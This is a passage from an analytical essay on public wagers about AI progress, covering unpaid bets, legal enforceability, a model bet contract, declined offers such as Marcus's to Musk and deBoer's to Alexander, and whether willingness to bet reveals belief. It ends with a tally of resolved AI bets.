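Annan learned this in a larger bet. In 2005 he bet two Russian solar physicists, Galina Mashnich and Vladimir Bashkirtsev, $10,000 that 2012–2017 would be warmer than 1998–2003. The US agency supplying the data changed its name during the bet, according to DeSmog's *A 12-Year-Old Bet on Global Warming Is About to Pay Out* (2017), but this caused no trouble. Annan won easily, but the physicists did not pay. Waldman (2018), in *Scientists bet $10K on the climate. Guess who lost*, reports Annan's claim that Bashkirtsev wanted a new bet for $100,000 instead. Annan declined because he didn't think the money would arrive. He wrote that "settlement risk was the biggest uncertainty right from the start". By early 2021 the two physicists had not answered his emails for two years,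 according to RealClimate (2021). RealClimate also mentions a bet on Arctic sea ice whose winners were still waiting for their money.

### Death, incapacity and early concession

If two bettors each have an 80% chance of being alive and well in 27 years, the chance that both will be is only 64%. Caplan's bets handle this differently. In the exam bet, Barnett has already paid, and Caplan's heirs keep the $500 if either man can't comply because of death or incapacity. This is simple but favors Caplan, since Barnett could die when he has almost won. In the bet with Karnofsky, death or incapacity cancels the payment, but a substitute judge still declares a winner. That spares the heirs a debt they never agreed to and still puts the result on the public record, so it is the better rule for a bet mainly about reputation.

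The side that expects something to happen can often collect early, while the side that doubts it must wait until the deadline. The terms of the bet with Karnofsky require payment and a public concession within three months of the result becoming unambiguous. Bettors should be free to concede sooner, as Barnett did over his benchmark bets, but nobody should have to. If Caplan had conceded to Steyn in 2016, as his friends advised, he would have paid out on a bet he went on to win.

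### Can the winner sue?

The law in England, Wales and Scotland now allows courts to enforce bets. Section 335 of the *Gambling Act 2005*, which took effect on 1 September 2007, provides that "the fact that a contract relates to gambling shall not prevent its enforcement". It does not apply to earlier agreements, so it would not have helped David Levy collect the unpaid part of his 1968 bet. Under section 296, people who make bets outside the course of a business do not commit the Act's offenses of providing facilities for gambling or using premises for it.

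The winner still needs a valid contract. According to the official notes to the *Gambling Act 2005*, a court can refuse to enforce a bet for the same reasons as any other contract, including mistake, illegality or lack of intention to be legally bound. Intention could be a problem for friendly bets. The text of the growth bet calls it "an honor commitment backed by reputation", and a loser could cite those words as evidence that nobody meant to create a legal debt.

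American states are often much stricter. The New York State Senate's *Illegal wagers, bets and stakes* (2014) outlaws any wager that depends on an "unknown or contingent event whatever", which seems to include progress in AI. Public.Law's *N.Y. General Obligations Law Section 5-411* (2014) makes contracts based on such wagers void. Escrow does not solve the problem, because the New York State Senate's *Contracts Relating to Wagering; Forfeiture and Recovery of Certain Property* (2014) lets a bettor sue the stakeholder to recover a deposit. The North Carolina General Assembly's *Gaming and betting contracts void* uses almost the same words as New York's ban but exempts licensed sports betting.

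Even where the law would help, a lawsuit over $100 or $1,000 would usually cost more than the debt, and the loser may live in another country. Most of these bets therefore depend on the loser caring about their reputation. Steyn, who had a public following and owed only $100, paid. Annan had hoped that the Russian physicists would value their professional reputations more than $10,000, but they did not pay him.

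### A model contract

In this invented contract, Ada and Ben live in England and bet $1,000 each on whether robots will be able to do a hotel cleaner's job.

| Clause | Failure it prevents |
|---|---|
| **Purpose.** Ada expects robots to do ordinary physical work as well as people by the end of 2053, and Ben doubts it. The test below decides the bet, even if it proves a poor measure of this. | A loser who thought the bet was about something else, as Steyn did |
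| **Test.** Ada wins if, before 1 January 2054, a robot cleans 12 hotel rooms in eight hours to the standard the hotel expects of its staff. It gets three attempts and needs one success. The reason for a failure doesn't matter. | Disputes over the number of trials or the cause of the result |
| **Meaning.** A robot is any machine that no person steers or advises during the attempt. | Words that change their meaning |
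| **Fresh test.** The judge chooses the hotel after Ada has named the robot and its makers have stopped changing it. | A robot that has practiced on the test |
| **No test.** Either side may arrange an attempt at its own expense. If neither does, the judge decides from public evidence. | A bet that nobody gets around to testing |
| **Judge.** Cleo decides, or Dev if she can't, or Esi if he can't. None of them may bet on the result. The judge rules within 90 days of the deadline or of a claimed success. | Bias, vetoes, delay and the death of a judge |
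| **No answer.** If the judge can't tell who won, nobody pays. | An ambiguous result like the one in the Rees–Pinker bet |
| **Stake.** The loser owes $1,000 in October 2026 dollars, adjusted by the US consumer price index or its official successor. | Inflation, and a data series that ends |
| **Payment.** The loser pays within 90 days of the ruling. There is no escrow, and either side may publish whether the payment arrived. | Lost investment returns, and a loser who ignores emails |
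| **Death.** If Ada or Ben dies or loses mental capacity before the ruling, nobody pays, but the judge still names a winner. | Claims against heirs, and a gap in the public record |
| **Concession.** Only a signed concession ends the bet early, and it is final. | Claims of victory before the result is known |
| **Law.** Ada and Ben intend this contract to be legally binding under English law. | A court finding that they never meant to create a debt |

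## Offers that were declined or never taken up

Several of the best-known offers to bet on AI never became bets, including two that Gary Marcus made to Elon Musk, the head of Tesla, and one that the essayist Freddie deBoer made to Scott Alexander.

### Marcus's five tests for Musk

At the end of May 2022, Musk tweeted that he expected AGI by 2029. Marcus offered to bet him $100,000 that he was wrong. In *Dear Elon Musk, here are five things you might want to consider*, Marcus listed five things he thought AI would still be unable to do in 2029:

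- watch a film and explain accurately who the characters are and what is going on
- read a novel and reliably answer questions that go beyond the literal text
- work as a competent cook in any kitchen
- write bug-free programs of more than 10,000 lines from a plain-language description, without gluing existing libraries together
- turn written proofs from the mathematical literature into a form that a computer can check

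Marcus offered Elon Musk a $100,000 bet, which Musk would win if AI managed at least three of the tasks Marcus set. *Elon Musk, these experts will bet you $500,000 that you're wrong* (Wadhwa and Marcus, 2022) reports that Vivek Wadhwa, a technology writer, matched Marcus's stake and that other people brought the total to $500,000 within days. Kevin Kelly offered to host the bet on Long Bets, next to the one between Kapor and Kurzweil. In an article for Duke CE, an executive-education provider, Wadhwa called it an "even-money bet", so Musk needed a 50% chance of winning to break even on average. Musk does not appear to have replied.

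Alexander was amused that Marcus had needed to write a new definition of AGI. In a note copied on the Astral Codex Ten Scene Wiki's *Gary Marcus* page, he says that people discussing AGI traditionally can't agree on what the term means, so they reinvent it every time. Shane Legg, a co-founder of DeepMind who coined the term in its current sense, said he was happy with Marcus's definition.

Musk would have a fair chance of winning this bet. Marcus's later ten-task bet with Miles Brundage includes all of these tests except the cooking one. AI can probably pass the test on novels by now and seems close to passing the one on proofs. If no robot can cook in an unfamiliar kitchen by 2029, AI has to pass three of the other four tests. Musk would then have an even chance of winning if AI had an independent chance of about 61% of passing each one. His bet is much less demanding than Brundage's, which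 requires AI to complete eight of the ten tasks.

In June 2024 Marcus clarified that a single system must pass the three tests, because three separate systems would not count as general. He could change the terms because nobody had accepted the bet. The original text only said "AI", so if Musk had accepted in 2022, the two could have had a serious dispute over whether separate systems qualified.

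### An offer its author would have refused

In April 2024 Musk made a bolder forecast, guessing that AI would be smarter than any one human "probably around the end of next year". Marcus offered to bet him $1 million that it would not be, and Damion Hankejh, an investor, offered to raise this to $10 million, as Marcus reports in *$10 million says we won’t see human-superior AGI*. Musk didn't answer, and his staff didn't reply when the *Wall Street Journal* asked about it. One of Marcus's readers had set up a prediction market on whether Musk would accept, and it gave a 93% chance that he wouldn't.

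Marcus agreed with the market and wrote in *Superhuman AGI is not nigh* that he wouldn't have taken the bet in Musk's place. He understood Musk to mean that AI would be able to do any intellectual work that any human can do, so he and Hankejh would have needed only one counterexample to win.

Marcus seems to have been right to read Musk's 2024 forecast as a claim that AI would be better than any person at everything. Musk could have objected that an AI can be smarter than any person without meeting that standard, but in 2025 he forecast "digital superintelligence" for that year or the next, and Taylor quotes him defining it as "smarter than any human at anything". Taylor judged the 2024 forecast mostly false, so Musk would almost certainly have lost the bet.

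### DeBoer's normal economy

In February 2026 deBoer, tired of arguing about AI, offered Scott Alexander a $5,000 bet that AI would not "meaningfully disrupt the economy in the next three years", payable on 14 February 2029, according to a reader of Astral Codex Ten who copied out the offer. In *I'm Offering Scott Alexander a Wager About AI's Effects*, deBoer writes that he will take extreme claims seriously when people can show him the effects, and that the safest assumption is always that tomorrow will be mostly like today.

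DeBoer chose economic statistics because he thought terms like AGI let people change the criteria later, according to a passage the economist Arnold Kling quotes in *AI and the Economy*. He would win only if all 17 of the following conditions held on the closing date. The Bureau of Labor Statistics (BLS) publishes the US employment figures.

| Area | What had to be true |
|---|---|
| Labor market | Unemployment at or below 18%; at least 68% of people aged 25–54 in the labor force; no BLS occupational category with half or more of its jobs gone |
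| Growth | Real GDP at most 30% below or 35% above its February 2026 level; productivity growth of at most 8% in any year and 20% over the three years |
| Prices and shares | S&P 500 at most 60% below or 225% above its February 2026 level; inflation averaging between −2% and 18% a year |
| Companies | Median profit margin in the Fortune 500 between 2% and 35%; the five largest companies at most 65% of the S&P 500's value |
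| Office work | Jobs in professional and business services down by at most 35%; jobs for software developers, accountants, lawyers, consultants and writers down by at most 45% combined; real median pay in computing and mathematical jobs down by at most 60%; graduates' median earnings at least 30% above those of people with only a high school education |
| Inequality | Gini coefficient, which runs from 0 for perfect equality to 1, below 0.60; the top 1% with under 35% of income; the top 0.1% with under 30% of wealth; median household income down by at most 40% relative to the mean |

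Many readers thought the limits were absurdly wide. DeBoer replied under Kling's post that unemployment had reached 15% only about five years earlier for reasons unrelated to AI, and that it was hard to set limits that an ordinary catastrophe would not break. This is a reasonable defense of the 18% unemployment limit, but it works less well for the growth limits, under which deBoer could have won in an economy that few people would call normal. Real GDP could rise by 10.5% a year for three years without exceeding its limit. The productivity limit is tighter, at about 6.3% a year, but is still more than double the 2.7% that TBPN Digest's *Writer Fredrik deBoer bets against AI economic apocalypse* (2026) gives for 2025.

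### Seventeen ways to lose

Although each limit is wide, deBoer had to stay inside all of them. If each condition had a 90% chance of holding and they were independent, his chance of winning would be

0.9¹⁷ ≈ 17%

Traders on Manifold's *Would Freddie deBoer win his proposed bet with Scott Alexander?* gave him about 60%, and so did Kling.

The two figures differ so much mainly because the conditions are correlated. If AI replaced many office workers, it would raise unemployment, cut wages and widen inequality. Several conditions would then fail together, but deBoer would lose only one bet. If the three years were uneventful, nearly all the conditions would hold. If all 17 held or failed together, his chance of winning would be 90%. The individual prices may also have been too low. One trader thought that no condition except the one on occupational categories had more than a 1 in 1,000 chance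 of failing.

He needed all 17 conditions to hold, so his chance of winning could not be higher than that of the least likely one. Manifold's *Will the US economy still be normal* market priced the conditions separately, and traders gave the one on occupational categories a 71% chance. For his overall chance to be 60%, the other 16 would need an 85% chance of all holding if that one did.

The word "category" makes that condition risky for deBoer. Kling worried that deBoer could lose the bet because some tiny occupation went from 200,000 jobs to 100,000. Manifold traders disagreed about whether the word meant the broad groups or the detailed occupations within them, and one suggested that interpreters and translators were already very vulnerable. In *zeshen's Shortform*, a LessWrong user sided with deBoer on everything except this condition. The BLS tracks more than 800 detailed occupations.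 If each had an independent 1 in 1,000 chance of losing half its jobs in three years, there would be a 55% chance of at least one doing so. DeBoer could have removed most of this risk by requiring a category to start with at least a million jobs.

### Alexander's counter-offer

Alexander declined the proposed date. In his reply, as quoted in Precariat Musings' *People are now making wagers on when the Singularity will kick off* (2026), he said that his median estimate for AGI was the early 2030s and that large economic effects might take a few years more. He added, "If you want to make the same bet for 2036, I'm game."

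DeBoer considered this an evasion. According to TBPN Digest, he told an interviewer that people who promise an upheaval within a few years retreat to a longer period when someone asks them to bet. Alexander had helped write *AI 2027*, a scenario of very fast progress, so deBoer had some reason to expect him to accept a near date. But the complaint fits people who predict mass job losses within two years better than it fits Alexander.

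Four months later, in *My AI Opinions*, Alexander (2026) gave a 25% chance of AGI by 2027 and a 50% chance by 2034, defining AGI as AI able to do 90% of knowledge-work jobs. He gave a 25% chance that AI would actually be doing half of those jobs less than three years after AGI, and a 50% chance that it would take less than ten. Multiplying the two 25% figures gives about a 6% chance that AI will be doing half of knowledge work by 2030. On those views, he was right to refuse the 2029 date unless he expected deBoer to lose because of a small occupation.

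His figures also make the counter-offer look less generous. If his estimates are independent and spread evenly between the dates he gives, AI has just under a 20% chance of doing half of knowledge work by 2036. At even odds, Alexander would therefore have had to rely on smaller changes to break one of the 17 conditions.

If "the same bet" meant the same limits, several of those limits could be broken without any upheaval. Over ten years, deBoer would lose if real GDP grew by 3.1% a year, or if the S&P 500 rose by 12.5% a year. If the 20% productivity limit applied to the whole period, growth of 1.9% a year would break it. He would stay within that limit if productivity kept growing at the previous decade's rate of 1.4% a year, but he would lose if it kept growing at its 2025 rate. The two men would have needed to widen the limits before signing, and neither seems to have proposed it.

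### Taelin's offer

Capability optimists have made offers too. In 2024 the programmer Victor Taelin said he was willing to bet up to $100,000 that his company, HOC, would have AGI by the end of 2025. Taylor quotes him defining AGI as an algorithm that can prove theorems as competently as he can in a proof assistant, a program that checks each step of a proof. Taylor judged the prediction false and does not mention anyone accepting the bet.

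An outsider had good reasons to hesitate, because Taelin knew far more about his company's work than anyone who might bet against him, as Arlazarov knew more than Levy about rook endings. The quoted offer includes no odds or adjudicator, and the standard was Taelin's own ability, which he was best placed to judge. The bet would also have been a poor test of AI in general, because Taelin would have lost if Google had built such a program and HOC had not. In 2025 he predicted that AGI would more likely than not arrive in 2026.

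### What to infer from a refusal

People who turn down a bet usually object to the odds, the proxy used to settle it, the judge, or betting itself, and some never reply. Readers can learn much about what these people believe only when they object to the odds, and can learn more if they also name terms they would accept, as Alexander did.

A reader of Astral Codex Ten offered to bet Alexander $3,000 to $1,000 that employment in knowledge work would not be collapsing by the end of 2027. The reader set the odds wrong by basing them on the 25% chance Alexander gave AGI by that year. Those stakes break even at 25%, but other readers pointed out that firms take years to adopt a technology, so a collapse could come well after AGI. Even at the 6% that applies to 2030, Alexander would expect to lose about $750. Refusing would suggest only that he gave a collapse by 2027 less than a 25% chance, which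 he had already made clear.

When someone declines a bet because they object to the proxy, outsiders learn less about the probability that person assigns to the outcome. One of the Manifold traders refused to bet on deBoer's conditions because deBoer could win despite unprecedented growth or lose because of layoffs in one occupation. Both criticisms are correct, and the trader could make them while expecting either man to be right. An outsider learns more by asking such a critic to suggest a better measure.

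Someone may also decline a bet because they distrust the judge, whatever their forecast. None of the people in these cases gave this reason, but neither of Marcus's offers named a judge, and "reliably" and "competent" leave a judge a lot of discretion. A challenger can rule out this reason by naming a judge the other side already trusts. If the other side still refuses, the odds or the proposition becomes a more likely explanation.

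Some people don't bet. A Manifold commenter who supplied useful BLS projections for deBoer's market said he doesn't make long-term bets. Outsiders can't infer anything about his forecast from that if he also turns down bets he expects to win. DeBoer chose Alexander partly because Alexander had long been interested in prediction markets, so Alexander could hardly object to betting in principle.

Musk's silence is hard to interpret. He may not have seen the offers, may have thought them too small to bother with, or may have agreed with Marcus about the odds. To someone with $200 billion, $500,000 is like 25 cents to someone with $100,000. Marcus would probably have had better luck with an offer open to anyone, since a single famous person can easily ignore a challenge. Grilo, who bet David Manheim on unemployment, has a standing offer to bet up to $10,000 with people who expect AI to advance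 quickly.

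## Whether willingness to bet is a fair test of belief

In 2013 someone asked on Twitter why people who favor betting don't bet more. Caplan blamed the other side, replying that "getting wrong people to bet is like pulling teeth", according to Econlib (2013). The case for treating a refusal as a sign of doubt has two premises and a conclusion:

- People act on their beliefs.
- A bet is an act whose payoff depends on whether a belief is true.
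- Someone who refuses odds that his stated belief makes favorable therefore doesn't hold that belief as firmly as he says.

The conclusion also requires that nothing else about the bet matters to him. Most objections to the argument are about that unstated assumption.

### Kant, Ramsey and de Finetti

Immanuel Kant made a version of this argument in 1781, calling betting the usual test of whether someone firmly believes something or has merely persuaded himself of it. In Kant's example, a man may state an opinion with complete assurance and happily bet one ducat on it, but at ten ducats he notices that he could be wrong. Caplan reprints the passage in Econlib's *Kant on Betting* (2014) and writes that it raised his opinion of Kant.

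Merle (2025), in *Kant's wager?*, argues that if everyone with a firm belief would bet on it, then refusing to bet shows a lack of conviction. Accepting a bet doesn't prove conviction, because people can bet without it. Kant wrote in 1781 that he might bet everything he owned that at least one of the visible planets has inhabitants, although nobody could have settled that bet at the time.

*Measuring Belief and Risk Attitude* (2019) explains that Frank Ramsey's proposal to measure belief by betting odds works only if the person maximizes expected value and the observer already knows how much that person values each outcome. Ramsey thought the method sound but inexact, because an extra pound matters less to a rich man, some people enjoy or dislike betting, and the offer of a bet may change the opinion it is supposed to measure.

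Bruno de Finetti, an Italian mathematician, developed a similar theory in the 1930s without knowing Ramsey's work. He asked a person to name a price at which she would either buy or sell a ticket that pays $1 if a given proposition is true. If she believes the chance is 40% but says 70 cents, an opponent can sell her the ticket, and she expects to lose 30 cents. De Finetti dealt with the changing value of money by assuming small stakes.

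### The dispute over Nate Silver's offer

In 2012 Nate Silver, who forecast elections for the *New York Times*, gave Barack Obama a 73.6% chance of re-election. The television host Joe Scarborough thought the race was 50–50 and called Silver a joke. According to The Week's *Was Nate Silver wrong to offer Joe Scarborough a bet on the election?*, Silver offered to bet him $1,000, and later $2,000, with the money going to the American Red Cross. The *Times*'s public editor, Margaret Sullivan, called the offer inappropriate and said it would help critics who wanted to portray Silver as partisan.

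In Marginal Revolution's *A Bet is a Tax on Bullshit* (2012), Alex Tabarrok replied that a bet costs a bullshitter more than an honest person, so willingness to bet signals honest belief. He argued that betting need not make Silver partisan, because Silver should be willing to take either side at the odds his model implied. Tabarrok suggested that the newspaper bet part of Silver's salary at those odds, choose his side at random, and tell him which side he had only after the election.

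Silver's offer was a poor test of Scarborough's belief. At even odds, someone who thinks a race is 50–50 expects to gain nothing, so he can refuse without contradicting himself. Silver could have fixed this by staking $1,500 against Scarborough's $1,000, which would still have been a good bet for Silver given his 73.6% forecast.

Tabarrok's random bet has a different flaw, which is that it doesn't penalize exaggeration on average. Suppose Silver privately puts Obama's chances at 60% but publishes 75%. If he has to buy a ticket that pays $1 if Obama wins for 75 cents, he expects to lose 15 cents. If he has to sell it, he expects to gain 15 cents. Since either side is equally likely, he expects to break even, though exaggerating makes his gains and losses vary more. De Finetti's version works better because the opponent picks the side. A critic who thought 75% was too high would sell Silver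 the ticket, leaving him with the expected loss.

### Risk and wealth

Kant took the man's hesitation at ten ducats for doubt, but his belief may not have changed at all. Suppose Ada has $50,000 and values every doubling of her money equally, as economists often assume. If she has wealth *W* and stakes *S* at even odds, she breaks even when her probability of winning is

*p* = ln(*W* / (*W* − *S*)) / ln((*W* + *S*) / (*W* − *S*))

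Ada needs to be barely more than 50% sure to accept a $100 bet, but 63% sure to accept a $25,000 bet. If she is 60% sure, she should accept the small bet and refuse the large one. Somebody with $5 million needs to be only 50.1% sure to accept the $25,000 bet, so a rich person's large bet may show less confidence than a poorer person's small one.

Defenders of betting can respond by proposing token stakes, as Hanson did when he suggested risking $10 a year. They can also offer better odds. If Ben stakes $50,000 against Ada's $25,000, the break-even probability is 33%. Ada's fear of losing raises the probability she needs to 50%, but she is 60% sure. Her fear therefore justifies refusing some large bets, but not every bet on the subject.

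### When a dollar is worth less to the winner

The usual break-even probability treats a dollar as equally useful whether the proposition comes true or not. Let *k* be the value to the bettor of a dollar if the proposition is true, relative to a dollar if it is false. If she stakes *a* on its being true against her opponent's *b*, she breaks even at

*p* = *a* / (*a* + *k* × *b*)

Suppose Ada stakes $10,000 on very fast growth against Ben's $40,000. The usual formula gives 20%. But suppose fast growth means 32% a year for five years, which would make everyone about four times as rich. If she again values each doubling equally, a dollar would then be worth a quarter as much to her, so

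*p* = 10,000 / (10,000 + ¼ × 40,000) = 50%

Ada could honestly give fast growth a 40% chance and still refuse stakes that look very generous. The same effect makes it harder to infer Ben's belief from his acceptance. If he too would be four times as rich with fast growth, paying $40,000 then would hurt him no more than paying $10,000 would now. He could therefore accept while giving fast growth any chance up to 50%, although the stakes suggest he gives it at most 20%.

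A person who expects to lose her job to AI is in the opposite position. If fast growth made her so much poorer that a dollar was worth four times as much to her, her break-even probability would be about 6%. She could take the bet as insurance, as Hawking did with his black hole bet, even if she thought fast growth was very unlikely. An ordinary bet on extinction is the extreme case in which *k* is zero, so she would break even only if she were certain of extinction.

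Better odds can correct for this if the bettors know roughly what *k* is. Ben would have to stake $160,000 to bring Ada's break-even probability back to 20%. Ada and Ben could instead tie the payment to GDP per head, so that it grows fourfold if everyone becomes four times as rich. Adjusting for consumer prices doesn't do this, because it keeps the payment's purchasing power the same while the winner's income rises.

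A bettor's other holdings create the same problem. *Bets do not (necessarily) reveal beliefs* (2013) argues that people should judge a bet as part of everything they own. An engineer with most of her savings in an AI company could sensibly bet against AI as a hedge, while a colleague with the same forecast but no stock could sensibly refuse. Cowen has suggested that scholars publish their investment portfolios, since those are their "real bets". Caplan answered on Econlib that a portfolio bundles too many questions. He is right that an index fund reveals little about any one forecast, but knowing about the engineer's shares would still help a reader interpret her bet.

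### A willing opponent as a warning

Someone may also refuse a bet because the other person wants to make it. In 1976 the mathematician Robert Aumann proved that two rational people who start from the same assumptions must assign the same probability to an event if each knows the other's probability, knows that the other knows theirs, and so on without limit. This holds even if they have seen different evidence.

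In 1982, the economists Paul Milgrom and Nancy Stokey showed that new private information can't give rational people a reason to trade with each other if they share their starting assumptions and have already made every trade that suits their needs, such as buying insurance. This is because an offer to trade is a sign that the other side knows something.

In the bet on a robot that assembles a wardrobe, Ada gave the robot a 40% chance and needed 25% to break even. Suppose she now thinks that half of her possible opponents have inside knowledge and will offer the bet only if they know the robot will fail. The other half would offer it anyway. An offer is then certain to come if the robot will fail, but has only a 50% chance of coming if it will succeed. After receiving one, she should put the robot's chances at

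0.40 × 0.5 / (0.40 × 0.5 + 0.60 × 1) = 25%

The offer has lowered her estimate to exactly the break-even point. She can turn it down without having lied about the 40%.

This is a serious concern in bets on AI, because employees of AI companies see results months before the public does. It also suggests a kinder explanation for Caplan's trouble finding opponents, which is that people have good reason to be wary of a bet offered by someone who has won more than 20 in a row.

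Defenders of betting can reply that the theorems assume too much. Marcus and Brundage know largely the same public evidence about AI and still disagree about what it implies, so they presumably started from different assumptions. Someone proposing a bet can also explain his reasons first, or name a price and let the other person choose a side. If Ada still says 40% after hearing Ben's reasons, she can no longer cite his hidden knowledge as a reason to refuse, unless she thinks he is holding something back.

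### Moral objections and bets for publicity

Some people think it wrong to gamble, or to profit from mass unemployment or a disaster. Others object that betting would harm debate. Cowen feared that expecting scholars to bet would become a "tax upon ideas". Caplan granted that it could be a tax on thinking out loud, but only for people who then refuse to back down after criticism. Hanson similarly held that people should bet only on claims they insist others accept. This answer is less help to a scholar who insists on a claim that no official statistic or contest will ever settle.

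A commenter on Overcoming Bias thought it undesirable for intellectuals to bet on their ideas, especially at even odds. A prediction market pays more for a correct idea that most people reject, while an even bet pays the same however popular the idea was. This is a good argument against even odds, but two people can get most of the market's benefit by agreeing that the one with the unpopular idea stakes less.

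Donating the winnings to charity removes the personal profit, but the bet is still gambling. Someone who objects to any bet can publish a probability and let others score it, as Christiano and Yudkowsky did. But a forecaster who exaggerates a probability loses nothing until someone checks the score, and then loses only reputation.

Publicity creates the opposite problem, because it encourages people to accept bets they don't believe in. If the attention is worth *v* dollars to a bettor whether she wins or loses, her break-even probability falls to

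*p* = (*a* − *v*) / (*a* + *b*)

If the attention from a public bet is worth $50 to a bettor, a bet at even stakes of $100 needs only a 25% chance of winning to break even, instead of 50%. At $10,000 each, the same attention lowers the break-even chance by only a quarter of a percentage point. Token stakes deal with risk aversion, but they are therefore also the most open to publicity-seeking. A public loss can also be embarrassing, which discourages betting, and for someone like Caplan the embarrassment may matter far more than $100.

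### Paying people for correct answers

Experiments on American voters give some evidence about how people talk when nothing is at stake. Democrats and Republicans often give different answers to factual questions, such as whether inflation fell under Ronald Reagan. A small payment for accuracy should bring their answers closer together if they are answering partly to show support for their party, but it shouldn't change much if they are sincere.

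*Partisan Bias in Factual Beliefs about Politics* (Bullock, Gerber and colleagues, 2015) reports two such experiments. In the first, part of a national survey in 2008, one group just answered the questions. The other entered a raffle for an Amazon gift card, and each correct answer improved their chances. The second, in 2012, recruited people through Amazon's Mechanical Turk website, and some of them also earned money for admitting that they didn't know. Payment for correct answers cut the gap between the parties by slightly more than half, and payment for "don't know" narrowed it further. In *Partisan Bias Diminishes When Partisans Pay* (Marginal Revolution, 2013), Tabarrok took this as evidence for his view of betting.

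*You Cannot be Serious* (Prior, Sood and Khanna, 2015) surveyed representative samples of American adults, 618 in 2004 and 1,511 in 2008. Each person answered five questions about economic subjects such as unemployment, the federal debt and the price of gas. Some earned money for each correct answer, $1 in 2004 and $2 in 2008. In 2008 a third group was not paid, but read a message saying accurate answers were really important to the research.

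Prior and colleagues measured bias by counting errors that favored a person's own party and subtracting errors that made it look bad. Because George W. Bush was president, underestimating unemployment favored Republicans and overestimating it favored Democrats. The table gives the difference in percentage points.

| Survey | No incentive | Appeal for accuracy | Payment |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2004 | 12.9 | – | 8.1 |
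| 2008 | 9.9 | 3.4 | 3.8 |
| Both | 11.5 | – | 6.1 |

Payment roughly halved the bias, but the appeal worked about as well and cost nothing. This weakens the case for betting in particular, since asking people to be careful may achieve much of what a stake does. The estimates are also rough. The combined effect of payment was 5.4 points with a standard error of 2.6, so the true effect could be very small or about twice as large.

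The money may have made people more honest, or it may have made them think harder, as the ten-ducat stake did for the man in Kant's example. Prior and colleagues allow for both, because some people may have known the uncomfortable answer and others may have stopped guessing in their party's favor. A payment also rewards whatever answer the researchers count as correct, so someone who thinks the official unemployment rate is a lie still earns $2 by giving that rate.

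Later work has mostly found smaller effects. Peterson and Iyengar (2021), in *Partisan Gaps in Political Information and Information‐Seeking Behavior*, let people look things up before answering and found that cheerleading widens partisan gaps only modestly. *Expressive Survey Responding* (2022) calls the evidence for insincere answers limited and ambiguous. Graham and Yair (2023) offered people bets on predictions related to Donald Trump's claim that fraud had cost him the 2020 election, and found very little sign that people who believed the claim were insincere.

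Matthew Graham then reanalyzed 44 studies covering 242 questions. Incentives and similar treatments reduced partisan bias by about 25% on average, according to a summary of his 2026 article, *Partisan 'Cheerleading' Accounts For About a Quarter of Survey Bias*. The correlation between the average Democrat's answers and the average Republican's rose only from 0.81 to 0.86. Bullock and colleagues left out questions on which unpaid Democrats and Republicans did not differ, which may be one reason they found a larger effect.

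The experiments closest to betting on AI involve predictions, whose answers nobody can look up, and two recent ones had conflicting results. After Trump's 2024 victory, Graham offered $2 for accurate predictions about the economy. PsyPost's *Expressive responding not to blame for partisan economic views after Trump win* reports that the partisan gap was 0.44 standard deviations without payment and 0.38 with it, a difference Graham did not count as evidence of insincerity. In preliminary results from the same election, reported in Rholes and Wabitsch's *When Talk Isn’t Cheap* (2026), incentives cut the partisan gap in inflation forecasts by about 70%.

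Talk without stakes therefore seems to exaggerate disagreement, typically by a modest amount. The disagreement that remains after payment isn't necessarily sincere, because $2 may be too little to outweigh the pleasure of supporting one's party. *Partisan Bias in Surveys*, a review of this research, concludes that the gaps between parties often don't reflect considered differences of belief, but that their cause is hard to determine. None of these studies supports the assumption that people who talk without betting are usually insincere. The studies are also an imprecise guide to AI researchers, who can gain or lose more by exaggerating than survey respondents can, because their followings and careers depend on their forecasts.

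### What acceptance and refusal can establish

When someone accepts a bet, the odds imply a minimum probability that she assigns to winning, but an observer has to adjust that minimum for everything else she stands to gain or lose. The bet is most reliable as evidence of her belief when the stake is large compared with the value of the publicity, the stake is small compared with her wealth, and she discloses her other interests.

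A single refusal to bet shows very little about what someone believes, contrary to Merle's reading of Kant, but it is stronger evidence of doubt when the terms are better. Suppose Carl says he is 95% sure of very fast growth but won't risk $10,000 to win $40,000. He may expect money to be worth less to him in a richer world, but for that alone to explain his refusal, a dollar then would have to be worth less than 1/76 of a dollar now. If he also refuses to risk $100 to win $400, fear of losing isn't a plausible explanation either.

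Carl may still distrust the judge, suspect that his opponent knows more, or object to gambling. In each case he could publish his 95% as a forecast for others to score. If he declines that too and gives no reason, listeners should doubt that he is 95% sure.

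## What the resolved bets show about skeptics and optimists

The few resolved bets partly support the view that skeptics were right until about 2022 and optimists have been right since. For example, David Levy, a skeptic, beat the chess programs of the 1970s, and four decades later people who bet on language and image models won against people who doubted them.

### Which bets count

The tables below cover bets on what AI systems can do, or how they will affect the economy or human survival. A bet qualifies if both sides are identifiable people or teams (a stable pseudonym is enough), the terms are definite enough to pick a winner, and each side stands to lose something, whether money, goods or a score against a published probability. Each set of terms gets one row, however many people joined a side.

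The odds column gives the optimist's break-even probability.

| Agreed | Optimist v. skeptic | Proposition | Deadline | Odds | Winner | Time to result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1968 | McCarthy, Michie and others v. Levy | A program beats Levy in a chess match | 1978 | 50% | Skeptic | 10 years |
| 1974 | CHAOS programmers v. Levy | A computer plays a rook ending correctly | 1975 | 50% | Skeptic | 1 year |
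| 1977 | Arlazarov v. Levy | Much the same | – | About 50% | Optimist | About 1 year |
| 2022 | Yudkowsky v. Christiano | AI wins gold at the IMO | July 2025 | 12% | Optimist | About 3½ years |
| 2022 | Tomás B. v. Barnett and Besiroglu | Two of seven AI milestones | January 2026 | 50% | Optimist | 11 and 20 months |
| 2022 | Helm-Burger v. Barnett and Besiroglu | The same | January 2030 | 75% | Optimist | 11 and 20 months |
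| 2022 | Alexander v. Vitor | An image model draws three of five scenes | June 2025 | 50% | Optimist | Almost 3 years |

Optimists have won five of these seven bets, including all four from 2022. Skeptics won two of the three early ones. Those early bets are weak evidence about skeptics in general, because Levy was the skeptic in all three, and in the largest he was also the one playing chess.

In two more bets the winner seems clear, but neither side appears to have announced a result.

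| Agreed | Optimist v. skeptic | Proposition | Deadline | Odds | Apparent winner | Time to result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2010 | Avent v. Lee | A driverless trip from Washington to Philadelphia | 2026 | 50% | Skeptic | 16 years |
| 2023 | azsantosk v. Vassar | AI wins gold at the IMO | 2026 | $500 staked | Optimist | About 2 years |

None of the bets seems to be in open dispute now.

The table omits four other results because they have no named opponent. Two favored the skeptics. Levy extended his chess bet and was still unbeaten in 1984, and Paul Christiano lost a bet on driverless cars. The other two favored the optimists. Yudkowsky lost money betting against AlphaGo in 2016, and Robin Hanson lost his bet on GPT revenue. Counting all four would make the settled score seven to four in the optimists' favor.

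### Driverless cars

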